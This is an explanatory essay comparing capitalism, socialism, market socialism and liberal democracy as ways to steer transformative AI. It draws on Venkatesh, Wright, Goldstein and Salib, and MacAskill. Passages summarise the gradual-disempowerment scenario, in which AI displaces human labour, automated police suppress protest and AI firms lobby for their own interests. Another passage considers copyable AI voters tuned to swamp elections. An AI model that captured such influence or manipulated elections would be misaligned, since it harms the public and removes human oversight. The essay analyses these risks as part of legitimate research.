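# Alternative Political and Economic Systems for Steering Transformative Technology, and How They Could Be Researched

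## What a political and economic system does, and how the present one steers technology

A political and economic system is the set of institutions through which a society decides what to produce, who gets the product and who makes the rules. These institutions include property law, markets, parliaments, central banks and planning offices. Most rich countries today combine private ownership of most businesses with competitive markets and an elected government that taxes and regulates them. People have proposed many other arrangements over the past two centuries and tried some of them, on scales from a single worker-run firm to the Soviet economy.

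Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in these alternatives. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they doubt that the present system can handle it well. Many of them expect it to arrive as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They are concerned with steering, which means influencing which technologies people build, how fast, who controls them and who benefits. Others reply that markets and democracy, whatever their faults, have a much better record than the systems that have replaced them. Readers need a handful of terms to follow the dispute, and the two that come up most, capitalism and socialism, are also the vaguest.

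### Capitalism, socialism and some terms from economics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks capitalism among the worst-defined keywords in the social sciences and humanities. In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) defines an economy as capitalist to the extent that private owners, or people acting for them, decide what to produce by right of ownership and under the pressure of market competition.

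The definition of capitalism has two parts, ownership and competition, and an economy can lack either. In a command economy, officials decide because they hold political power, and they face no competitors. A feudal lord decides by birthright, which nobody can buy from him. Worker cooperatives may sell in a fiercely competitive market, but their members decide because they work there, so an economy consisting mostly of cooperatives would have markets without being capitalist. Venkatesh, who later argues that capitalism serves people in the far future badly, treats being capitalist as a matter of degree. No economy is purely capitalist, since states always take some part in production, and in everyday use the word "capitalism" means a mixture that is mostly capitalist.

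The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006), in *Compass Points*, defines capitalism partly by class, with most people earning their living by selling their labour to those who own the means of production. For most purposes the two definitions cover the same countries, but advanced AI could change that. If machines did nearly all the work for private owners competing in markets, the economy would still be capitalist in Venkatesh's sense, but hardly in Wright's.

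Socialist systems vary, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* entry, they all share at least social, democratic control over the bulk of the means of production (land, factories, tools and so on). State ownership alone does not meet that standard. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* entry points out, the Soviet constitution declared that the means of production belonged to all the people, but officials who answered to no electorate controlled them. The entry therefore distinguishes legal from effective ownership. The distinction also applies to large companies, which shareholders own on paper but managers run.

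Socialists disagree about whether their system needs economic planning, which allocates resources by an explicit plan instead of by market prices. Under central planning, the best-known form, an authority collects information from firms and consumers, works out how much of everything to make and sends each firm its target. Market socialists would keep markets for goods and labour but change who owns firms. In the philosopher David Schweickart's model, for example, workers manage their own enterprises, lease the equipment from the state and sell what they make at market prices, while public banks direct investment.

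Liberal democracy is a political arrangement in which citizens choose their government in competitive elections and the law protects individual rights against that government. This definition doesn't specify who owns the factories. In the debate over AI, some defenders of the present system use "liberalism" to mean a market economy combined with democratic government.

Many criticisms of markets rely on two concepts from economics, externalities and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, a firm that burns coal pays for the coal but not for the damage its emissions do to others, many of them not yet born. The standard proofs that competitive markets are efficient assume that there are no externalities. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving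 less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each beneficiary can wait for someone else to pay.

Venkatesh combines the two ideas in an invented case about Alphabet, the parent company of Google. Suppose Alphabet develops a technology that makes human extinction less likely. Everybody would be safer whether or not they had contributed, so few would contribute, and a company that cared only about profit would deploy the technology only if doing so cost less than the extra safety was worth to its own shareholders. Now suppose Alphabet has a slightly useful AI system that makes extinction more likely. Selling it could still be profitable, since most of the expected harm would fall on other people. Venkatesh stipulates the risks in both cases, and estimating them for real AI systems is a separate and much harder problem.

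### Five questions in place of two labels

Since every real economy is a mixture, it helps to take systems apart. Five questions cover most of what the proposals disagree about:

1. Who owns the productive assets?
2. How does the economy allocate resources: by market prices, by a plan, or by some of each?
3. What does the economy aim at? Profit and rising GDP are the usual answers. Post-growth proposals would put wellbeing within environmental limits in their place.
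4. Who makes the collective decisions, including those about the direction of technology?
5. How does the system deal with rivals, meaning states and companies that follow different rules and may gain from its restraint?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Norway is a good example because its government publishes what it owns and why. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *What the State owns* (2026) lists 69 companies whose state shareholdings the ministries manage directly, and sorts nearly all of them by the state's aim as an owner. The state seeks the highest return it can sustain from some, mostly companies with competitors, and pursues a public policy goal through others, which usually face little competition.

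| Company | Business | State's share | State's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Oil and gas | 67% | Return |
| Statkraft | Electricity generation | 100% | Return |
| DNB Bank | Banking | 34% | Return |
| Statnett | Electricity grid | 100% | Policy goal |
| Vinmonopolet | Retail monopoly on wine and spirits | 100% | Policy goal |
| Graminor | Plant breeding | 28.2% | Policy goal |

The Norwegian state wholly owns the electricity companies Statkraft and Statnett, but only Statkraft is run to earn a return. The state owns little more than a quarter of Graminor, yet it still wants a policy result from those shares. At the end of 2025, its stakes in the return-seeking companies were worth 1,073 billion Norwegian crowns. Of that, 861 billion was in shares listed on the Oslo stock exchange, where private investors also trade. The state also holds direct stakes in oil and gas licences, in fields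 operated by companies such as Equinor and the American firm ConocoPhillips. Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* reports a valuation of 1.41 trillion crowns for those, more than the state's stakes in all the return-seeking companies combined.

Singapore combines the same elements differently. The *2026 Index of Economic Freedom*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ranks it first in the world, with 84.4 points out of 100. Yet the government owns nearly all the land and leases out public housing for 99 years, so policy shapes what look like market prices, according to a commentary on Academia.sg. The same commentary describes the rules as clear for most businesses but much less clear for citizens who want to contest the government. Singapore and Norway therefore differ greatly on the fourth question, although both have open markets and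 extensive state ownership.

Whether any of this counts as socialism depends on the definition. The economist Ali Zeytoon-Nejad (2025), in *The Quantitative Comparative Economics*, scored 135 countries by their distance from three model systems, using data on how each country organises economic activity, who owns the means of production and how big its government is. Norway ranks among the twenty most socialist, along with Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. But by socialism Zeytoon-Nejad means a mixed economy with high taxes and a generous welfare state, which would not meet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. He presents the indices as free of subjective judgement, which is hard to reconcile with his definitions of capitalism as "natural" and communism as "fabricated". Placing systems on a continuum is still better than sorting them into categories. However, his measure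 leaves out politics, which matters a great deal for steering technology.

The choice between capitalism and socialism is therefore too coarse for this problem. Someone can want the public to share in AI companies' profits without wanting a planned economy, or want citizens to have a say before a company releases a dangerous model without minding who owns the company.

### Wright's three tests

A new combination of answers still has to be better than the old one, and Wright proposes judging this by desirability, viability and achievability. These criteria are nested: only some desirable alternatives are viable, and only some of those are achievable.

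A desirable alternative is one that would be good if it existed. Much political philosophy considers only desirability, and Wright finds that it gives little detail about institutions. For instance, the Marxist principle that people should give according to ability and receive according to need leaves almost entirely open which institution would carry it out.

A system is viable if, once in place, it would go on producing the benefits that people wanted from it. Wright, himself a Marxist, gives central planning as an example of a system that failed this test. Socialists expected a rational plan to serve people better than the disorder of the market, but the plan's unintended effects defeated that purpose. Viability can also depend on the society in which a system operates. An unconditional basic income, a regular payment made to everyone without conditions, might work in a country with a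 strong work ethic and sense of common obligation but fail in a more atomised one. It is therefore risky to apply the results of a trial in one country to another.

An alternative is achievable if people could get to it from where they are now. That depends on how strong its supporters and opponents are, and on conditions that neither side controls. Wright gives two reasons to study systems that nobody can bring about at present. First, nobody knows what will become possible later, so it is worth having a workable design ready. Second, social limits, unlike the speed of light, depend partly on what people believe about them. A society convinced that no alternative could work will not attempt one. The second reason seems correct, but a mistaken belief that a design is viable can also lead people to try it, as with central planning.

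The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a fair comparison sets ideals against ideals and actual systems against actual systems. An ideal system will nearly always look better than a real one, whether the comparison is between an imagined socialism and the real United States or between a textbook market and the real Soviet Union.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Private companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and they need a great deal of capital to do it. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors like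 these do not choose which models to train, but they affect how much computing power a company can afford, and most of them judge a company by the profit they expect from it.

The company's executives decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and the board appoints the executives. Anthropic has tried to loosen the usual tie between owning a company and controlling its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the firm who can appoint and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority of them. The firm is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. By Venkatesh's definition, this makes Anthropic somewhat less capitalist than an ordinary company, because people who do not own it influence its decisions. It does not make the company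 democratic, since the public does not elect the five. The trust also binds only Anthropic, so competitors can still build what Anthropic declines to.

Governments can quickly overrule all of these people. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had temporarily disabled both models for every customer (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). States use export controls to keep technology from their rivals, so the answer to the fifth question already affects who may use an AI model. The order is also relevant to the fourth question, because the foreign users it covered have no vote in US elections. Their loss of access looks much like an externality, produced this time by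 a political decision.

Governments have milder instruments too. The United States has a voluntary testing framework under which developers give the government access to models before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and fine companies that break them. The Act also requires clear disclosure of realistic AI-generated content. These tools let a government inspect a model, restrict it or punish its maker, but they give it much less influence over what companies set out to build, which is where steering would have to begin.

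Weyl and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft Research, attribute part of the difficulty to funding. They write that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, only a tiny fraction of a dollar goes to the schools, laws and civic bodies that have to cope with the results, though they don't give a figure. Anthropic's share sale gives some idea of how much money goes into making AI more capable.

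## The argument for studying alternatives

Investors' money limits how fast AI companies can build, and people not yet born, who may bear some of the worst results, have no money to invest. Venkatesh thinks problems like this are a reason to study other economic systems. He makes a short case in a forum essay, "Why not socialism?", and a longer one in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*. He wrote both partly for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

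The short argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The world economy allocates resources worse than it could.
2. Concern for others can move people and institutions to behave better.
3. So a system that relied more on concern for others, and less on self-interest, might be both feasible and better, and such systems deserve research.

Effective altruists can hardly reject the premises. If the economy already put resources where they did most good, donations would have nothing to correct, and if nobody cared about strangers, nobody would donate. But charity works when a small minority gives, whereas an economy that ran on generosity would need it from nearly everyone, so the second premise supports less than it seems to. Venkatesh answers that effective altruists have no good reason to think they are so special, especially if social conditions changed, but he offers little evidence for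 this hope about human behaviour. He also uses "socialism" here to mean any movement towards a more altruistic economy, regardless of who owns the means of production.

### Weak and strong anticapitalism

The longer argument starts from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Venkatesh cites an estimate of 100 trillion future people, more than ten thousand for each person alive today, and notes that other researchers put the figure far lower. His argument requires only that effects on these people count for something when we judge an economic system.

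Markets could take some account of future people. The philosopher John Broome imagines a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She plants whichever she expects to sell for more. What her buyer will pay depends on what the next buyer is expected to pay, and so on, so the tastes of the final customers affect what she plants now. Venkatesh replies that this works only if the chain of owners holds for the whole period. A revolution, a conquest or a collapse would break it, so the forester has almost no financial reason to care about customers ten thousand years away. Dangerous AI makes the problem worse, because a system that wiped out humanity would leave no final customers.

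Investors also discount the future, meaning they value a benefit less the later it arrives. Long-term US government debt has paid about 1.7% a year after inflation over 30 years. At that rate, an investor would prefer $20 today to $400 million in a thousand years. A planner who cared equally about every generation would also discount, but only for the chance that society won't be there to enjoy the benefit. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change put that chance at 0.1% a year. At 0.1%, $20 today is worth as much as about $54 in a thousand years.

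This comparison exaggerates the gap. Venkatesh says discounting is ultimately about wellbeing and dollars are only for illustration, but 1.7% is a rate on money. An extra dollar does less for a richer person, so if incomes grow, even an impartial planner will discount money faster than wellbeing. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, is r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on money, δ is the rate on wellbeing, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, r is 1.4%, not far below the bond rate. The gap returns if growth stops, as Venkatesh thinks it eventually must. Company managers may also discount more steeply than bondholders, because they can leave before a project pays off. Still, the argument from externalities is the stronger of the two.

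The obvious defence of capitalism is that it produces growth. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that because growth compounds, markets look better the more weight we give to the distant future. Venkatesh doubts that capitalism deserves all the credit for modern growth, or that it will always be the fastest system. Growth also can't compound for ever. After 10,000 years at 2% a year, the economy would be 10¹⁹ times today's world GDP for every atom in the galaxy. Faster growth may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Past growth therefore doesn't settle the case for capitalism, though these objections leave open whether any other system would grow as fast.

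Venkatesh concludes that the economy should be less capitalist than it is, which he calls anticapitalism in a weak sense. Governments could tax harmful side effects, pay for research on catastrophic risks, or take industries such as AI and biotechnology out of capitalist control. In the forum discussion that followed Venkatesh's article in January 2025, Matthew Barnett pointed out that most economists already favour taxes and regulation to correct market failures, and few would call themselves anticapitalists. He is right about the taxes, but nationalising AI would go well beyond mainstream economics. *Ethics of the Far Future* replies to Venkatesh's earlier work and rejects the inference from longtermism to anticapitalism altogether.

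In the strong sense, anticapitalism means replacing capitalism as the main way of organising production. That conclusion needs several more premises.

| Premise | Weak sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term effects count when we judge an economy | Needed | Needed |
| Market prices and investors give too little weight to future people | Needed | Needed |
| Faster growth does not make up for this | Needed | Needed |
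| Governments or other bodies can correct it without doing more harm | Needed | Needed |
| Wealthy owners would block or undo the corrections | Not needed | Needed |
| Some feasible non-capitalist system would do better | Not needed | Needed |
| The gain would exceed the cost of changing over | Not needed | Needed |

Venkatesh supports the premise about wealthy owners by pointing to lobbying, ownership of the media and the threat to withdraw investment. Unions and voters with a stake in the matter have defeated owners before, for example over child labour, but future people can neither strike nor vote. He leaves the premise about the cost of change open, and accepts that longtermists might do better to pursue moderate reforms.

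The premise that another system would do better is the hardest to establish. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Hussain on the Market* (2025) that a critique of capitalism must name a problem that other feasible systems do not share, or else it is only a complaint about the human condition. The neglect of future people may fail this test, because they can't vote under socialism either, and elected planners might neglect them just as investors do. Venkatesh responds that voters are free to be altruistic at the ballot box, while a firm that puts altruism before profit loses to its competitors. That is plausible, but it compares motives and doesn't show how well any particular set of institutions would turn those motives into decisions. Venkatesh himself is more confident of the weak claim than of the strong one.

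### Racing, and becoming unnecessary

Competition also affects AI companies more immediately. In Venkatesh's invented case, Alphabet has a slightly useful but dangerous AI system that would mostly harm outsiders. If the managers care about the future and hold the system back, shareholders get no return on it, new capital goes to less careful firms, and the chief executive loses her job. Her successor expects a competitor to release something equally dangerous anyway, so she releases the system rather than risk losing her job without making anyone safer.

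Everyone who runs Alphabet in the story may have good intentions, but the story assumes that a rival is close behind and that no government steps in. A rule binding every firm would remove the competitive pressure without changing who owns them, provided that the firms' home countries were not also racing each other.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger, which could arise even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People influence the economy and the state partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms and governments can't do without them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. AI that replaced human work could undo this in steps:

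1. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that keep people in charge.
2. Less income goes to workers, so households have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what households want.
3. Governments come to live off taxes on AI profits, and lose less revenue if they neglect their citizens' education or health.
4. Automated police and armies replace people who could have refused an order, and better surveillance makes protest easier to stop.
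5. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.

The third step has a precedent in states that depend on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

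People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which households live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems make most of the economic decisions. In the extreme outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Redistribution would help people financially but could make the political problem worse, because a government that pays everyone's income has leverage over citizens who no longer have the influence that came from funding it.

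Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They call for basic research into how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, serving people. (The ecological economist Daniel O'Neill raises a related worry about growth, which he calls the "economic alignment problem".) Their paper does not argue for socialism, and much of its reasoning would also apply to a socialist state, since a planned economy staffed by machines would need its citizens no more than a capitalist one would.

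The obvious reply is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and political mobilisation that usually accompany a major new technology. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that competition between firms and between states would put whoever held back at a disadvantage, and that each attempt to protect one part of society would put more strain on another. A resistance movement would also need to know what to demand, and few proposals have been worked out so far.

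### Objections and replies

**The record of socialist states.** In the forum discussion of Venkatesh's article, a commenter with the username Ebenezer Dukakis argued that anyone who promotes anticapitalism has to understand why it caused so much misery in the past and how to avoid repeating it. In "Why not socialism?", Venkatesh grants that the human costs were immense and that one would rather have lived in West Germany than in East Germany. But he also lists successes, such as Cuban health care, and suggests that better technology could help future attempts. Faster computers would help if planners failed because they couldn't process enough information, but not if the problem was that officials who answered to nobody looked after themselves first. The record is strong evidence against repeating one-party central planning, and weaker evidence about designs that keep elections and markets.

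Another commenter, Joseph, suspects that most effective altruists have no coherent idea of what would replace capitalism. Venkatesh says that designing a replacement is beyond the scope of his article. He offers state schools and Wikipedia as proof that people can produce public goods outside capitalist firms, although both depend on mostly capitalist economies for taxes or equipment. The lack of a clear replacement is a good reason not to replace capitalism yet, but it doesn't justify avoiding research, since nobody would need the research if a design already existed.

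**Low tractability.** It is hard to see how one person could change an economic system. Venkatesh answers that large movements have done so, which is true, but many large, well-funded movements have also failed. This objection weakens the case for research as well as adoption, because a design nobody will ever use is worth little.

**Lost donors.** Joseph also warned that effective altruist organisations would draw ridicule if they came out against capitalism. Venkatesh accepts that scaring off capitalist donors is the main risk, but says it would be dangerous for a movement to fit its beliefs to its donors' fears. He is right, but the lost money would still matter, because some of it pays for work on malaria and AI safety. A research group willing to publish results unfavourable to socialism would probably frighten fewer donors than a campaign would.

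Critics argue that any economic system would build AI, and that the choice of system makes little difference to the risk. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and had terrible accidents, including the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Chernobyl. China's government sets many of the priorities of its AI industry. The usual reply is that a firm stands to gain enormously from automating work, while a government also has to worry about unemployment and unrest, and so might move more slowly. That may be true of a government with no serious rivals, but one that fears falling behind another country has much the same motive to hurry as a company does. Changing who owns AI in a single country would therefore leave much of the problem in place, so any design worth studying has to include a way of dealing with rivals.

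### What research might be worth

Adopting a new system is justified only if a particular design is better than what we have and the benefits of changing outweigh the harms. Research is much easier to justify, because it requires only a fair chance that something better exists and that investigation would help find it. Research can also be useful by showing that an attractive design would fail. Dukakis is very critical of anticapitalist advocacy but wants people to build small prototypes of alternative systems.

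The value of the research depends on the chance that a better feasible design exists, the chance that researchers find it, the chance that a society then adopts it because of their work, and the gain if it does. *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks down the value of working for socialism in a similar way.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and each factor in the table has its middle value. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, which is $3 billion, or thirty times the cost. Each entry in the last column varies one factor and keeps the others at their middle values.

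| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Expected benefit, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better design exists | 10% | 30% | 60% | $1 billion to $6 billion |
| Researchers find it, if it exists | 3% | 10% | 30% | $900 million to $9 billion |
| A society adopts it, if they find it | 0.001% | 1% | 10% | $3 million to $30 billion |
| Total gain from adopting it | $2 trillion | $10 trillion | $50 trillion | $600 million to $15 billion |

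The chance of adoption is the only factor low enough at the bottom of its range to make the programme not worth its cost by itself. With the other factors at their middle values, the benefit equals the cost when the chance of adoption is about 1 in 3,000. If the same $100 million could do $1 billion worth of good elsewhere, the chance would have to be 1 in 300 for the programme to match that. Since the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold, but adoption matters most because its range is the widest. The wide range seems reasonable, since nobody has a good way to tell whether the chance that a country reorganises its economy because of a research programme is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

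A longtermist could use a far larger gain in this calculation by counting the benefits to all future people. Almost any chance of adoption would then justify the programme. But the same reasoning would also justify any other project with a tiny chance of improving the far future, so the calculation would no longer help anyone choose between them.

The example also assumes that researchers never recommend a bad design, but supporters of central planning expected it to work. If there is a 5% chance that the programme endorses a design that would lose $10 trillion, and the same 1% chance of adoption, the expected loss is $5 billion. This exceeds the $3 billion benefit, so a higher chance of adoption makes the programme worse. If the chance of a wrong endorsement is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 billion and the programme has an expected net benefit of $1.9 billion after its costs. Whether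 the research does good or harm therefore depends on how well researchers can tell good designs from bad ones, and the chance of adoption determines the size of the effect.

Research could also be useful even if no one replaces capitalism. Dukakis gives the example of corruption, which often causes central planning to fail. A well-designed alternative would probably need a remedy for it, and an ordinary capitalist democracy could use the same remedy. If the programme has a 20% chance of producing something like this, governments have a 10% chance of adopting it, and the gain from adoption is $100 billion, the expected benefit rises by $2 billion. That is two-thirds as much as the chance of finding a whole new system adds. A government could also try the remedy in one department first.

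## The case for keeping markets and democracy

Any alternative has to beat the present system. In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that liberalism is the best system even for a distant future with superhuman AI and settlements around other stars. By liberalism they mean market economies governed democratically.

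The research discussed in Forethought's podcast episode *Liberalism Forever* is about which institutions are most likely to find good outcomes as conditions change. It doesn't try to describe the best future, since people disagree too much about what that would contain. The method is to take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, work out what each one assumes, and check whether AI, space settlement or explosive growth would break the assumption. The speakers' "null hypothesis" is that existing institutions may already hold most of the answers, though the speakers expect those institutions to need updating, perhaps radically.

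### What the welfare theorems prove

Goldstein and Salib give three reasons to value markets: prices draw out knowledge scattered among millions of people, competition rewards innovation, and trade allocates goods efficiently. The efficiency claim rests on two theorems about Pareto efficiency, which economists proved in the 1950s. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

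- **The first welfare theorem** states that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It assumes that everything people care about has a market price, including goods delivered in the future, and that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices. It also assumes that there are no externalities, that buyers and sellers have the same information, and that people always want a little more of something.
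- **The second welfare theorem** states that a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. It needs further assumptions, the main ones being that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes and that production has no economies of scale. The redistribution also has to be lump-sum, which means that nobody can change what they pay or receive by behaving differently.

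Neither theorem shows that markets maximise welfare, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the forum discussion of William MacAskill's (2026) essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A great outcome for one person and misery for eight billion can be Pareto efficient. The second theorem does cover the best outcome, but Ord noted that reaching it often depends mostly on the transfer of wealth. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets need taxes and transfers alongside them.

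They go too far, however, in claiming that even a superintelligent planner that wanted to maximise welfare could not in principle do better than markets, because markets with lump-sum transfers can already reach any efficient allocation. Real governments can't make such transfers. An income tax isn't lump-sum, because people can reduce it by working less, and a tax on what they could have earned would require the government to know their abilities. A planner that knew people's abilities could do better than markets with the taxes governments use now. But a government with the same AI could use that knowledge to improve its taxes, so the welfare theorems don't settle which would do better.

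AI companies also fit the assumptions badly. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, while running another copy costs little by comparison. This economy of scale tends to leave a few large sellers that can influence prices.

### Four market failures

Goldstein and Salib therefore treat market failure as the crucial question, and examine four kinds.

**Concentration.** MacAskill worries that whoever reaches the resources of space first will keep them. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so one country or company could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners don't stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.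 Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, high prices encourage people to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies.

Trade changes who uses a resource, but it doesn't make the first owner poorer, since the buyer has to pay. The example of Standard Oil also depends on a government strong enough to break the company up, as the US government did in 1911. A company with most of the solar system's energy might be stronger than any government. Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could monopolise solar energy, because newcomers could always build more collectors, but newcomers can do that only while some sunlight is unclaimed.

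**Externalities.** Goldstein and Salib argue that most external harms are local, like the risk a driver poses to other people on the road. They say effects that reach everyone are more often good, such as scientific discoveries, which become more valuable as the population grows. They add that AI could help governments measure harms and tax them accurately. Their argument is too optimistic about dangerous technology. In the same paper, they also use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", on which new technologies may put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. If Bostrom is right, a single sale could endanger millions of people who had no part in it.

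**Transaction costs.** AI could make it cheaper to write contracts, check quality and detect fraud. The Coase theorem predicts that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone had full information, a polluter and its neighbours would agree on the efficient amount of pollution, whoever held the legal rights at the start. But people who haven't been born yet can't join the bargaining, however little it costs. On another Forethought podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed how cheap transactions could allow attacks that overload courts and regulators.

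**Discounting.** Someone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib admit that such people would prefer investments whose returns they could keep, though they might also pay for research because they would live to enjoy the faster growth. This argument doesn't help with the next few decades, when people with ordinary lifespans will make the decisions about AI.

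Some of the four failures are more serious than others, but none is an argument for central planning, which would have to solve the same problems. Goldstein and Salib compare markets mainly with central planning and with common ownership of space. They don't consider market socialism, although most of their arguments for markets would also apply to it. Their case is therefore stronger on how to allocate resources than on who should own them.

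### Five arguments for democracy

| Argument | Why democracy helps | Goldstein and Salib's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | Voters' individual mistakes cancel out | Weaker |
| Public goods | Leaders need too many supporters to bribe them all | About as strong |
| Commitment | The rich can make a promise to share that the poor will believe | Uncertain, perhaps stronger |
| Error correction | Voters can remove bad leaders without violence | Stronger |
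| Compromise | Groups with different values can settle disputes peacefully | Stronger |

The argument that majorities judge better than individuals goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this advantage to matter less once technology makes individuals very accurate. AI could also weaken the argument if most voters consult the same model, because they will then make the same mistakes and adding more voters won't help.

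The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, a model of what leaders must do to stay in power. Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend in a country of 10 million adults. An autocrat who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader needs about 5 million supporters and could give each only $2,000. If the same money spent on roads and schools would be worth $3,000 to every adult, then even if both leaders care only about staying in power, the elected leader does better to build them, while the autocrat does better to pay the generals and officials.

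The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that extending the vote lets the rich commit to redistribution. When a revolution looks likely, the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor know that the threat of revolution will fade and that the rich could then cut taxes again, so they have no reason to accept a promise of higher taxes. The vote is hard to take back, so it lets the poor keep setting taxes after the threat has passed.

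### Voters that anyone can copy

AI systems might eventually take part in markets and elections themselves. Goldstein and Salib think markets could still work if they did. If an AI system works for a particular person, courts can punish that person for what it does. If it has goals of its own, Goldstein and Salib would give it legal rights and duties, so that it has something to lose. This requires a way to tell AI systems apart and a police force able to deal with them.

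Elections are harder to adapt. Raising a human voter takes 18 years or so, and the child may disagree with its parents. A rich person could produce a million AI voters quickly and tune them to agree with every word of a manifesto. With one vote for each AI, whoever could buy the most computing power would win. Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies:

- deny the vote to AIs that act for a particular person, since that person already has one
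- cap the share of the total vote that AIs can hold
- limit how fast AIs can reproduce
- require random variation in the political views of new AIs, or give them all basic liberal values

Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Letting the state decide which political values new voters start with fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because it gives up some of the open disagreement that is supposed to make democracy work. A cap avoids this problem, but if AIs turn out to have interests that matter morally, it would leave a large part of the population permanently underrepresented. They leave the choice open until people know more about whether AIs have wellbeing.

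### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib also criticise two proposals from philosophers who study the far future. They call the proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism because they sound liberal in the abstract but might not be in practice.

Viatopia is MacAskill's word for a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go. He doesn't want to aim directly at a utopia, since most past utopias now look dreadful. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one by one is not enough, because AI will produce many huge problems at once and people will need a way to choose among them. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and institutions that keep options open and let better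 arguments win.

In a footnote, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib test this definition with a hypothetical coup, in which a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of success and, if it succeeded, would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum, just enough to be a viatopia. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10% (0.2 × 50%), but someone determined to reach a viatopia would support it because it is the only option with any chance of producing one.

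MacAskill has good answers to this objection. His definition describes a target, which doesn't imply that people should maximise the chance of reaching it by any means. A society's whole history also counts under the definition, so people may hold that a future reached through dictatorship can never be near-best. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he was "very pro distribution of power". He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, and that the people who win absolute power tend to be worse than average. His biggest worry about spreading power widely is extortion, such as someone threatening to open the cruellest possible factory farm unless others pay them not to.

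Viatopia's vagueness is harder to defend. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Institutions designed to let better arguments win could become illiberal if someone had to decide which arguments were better.

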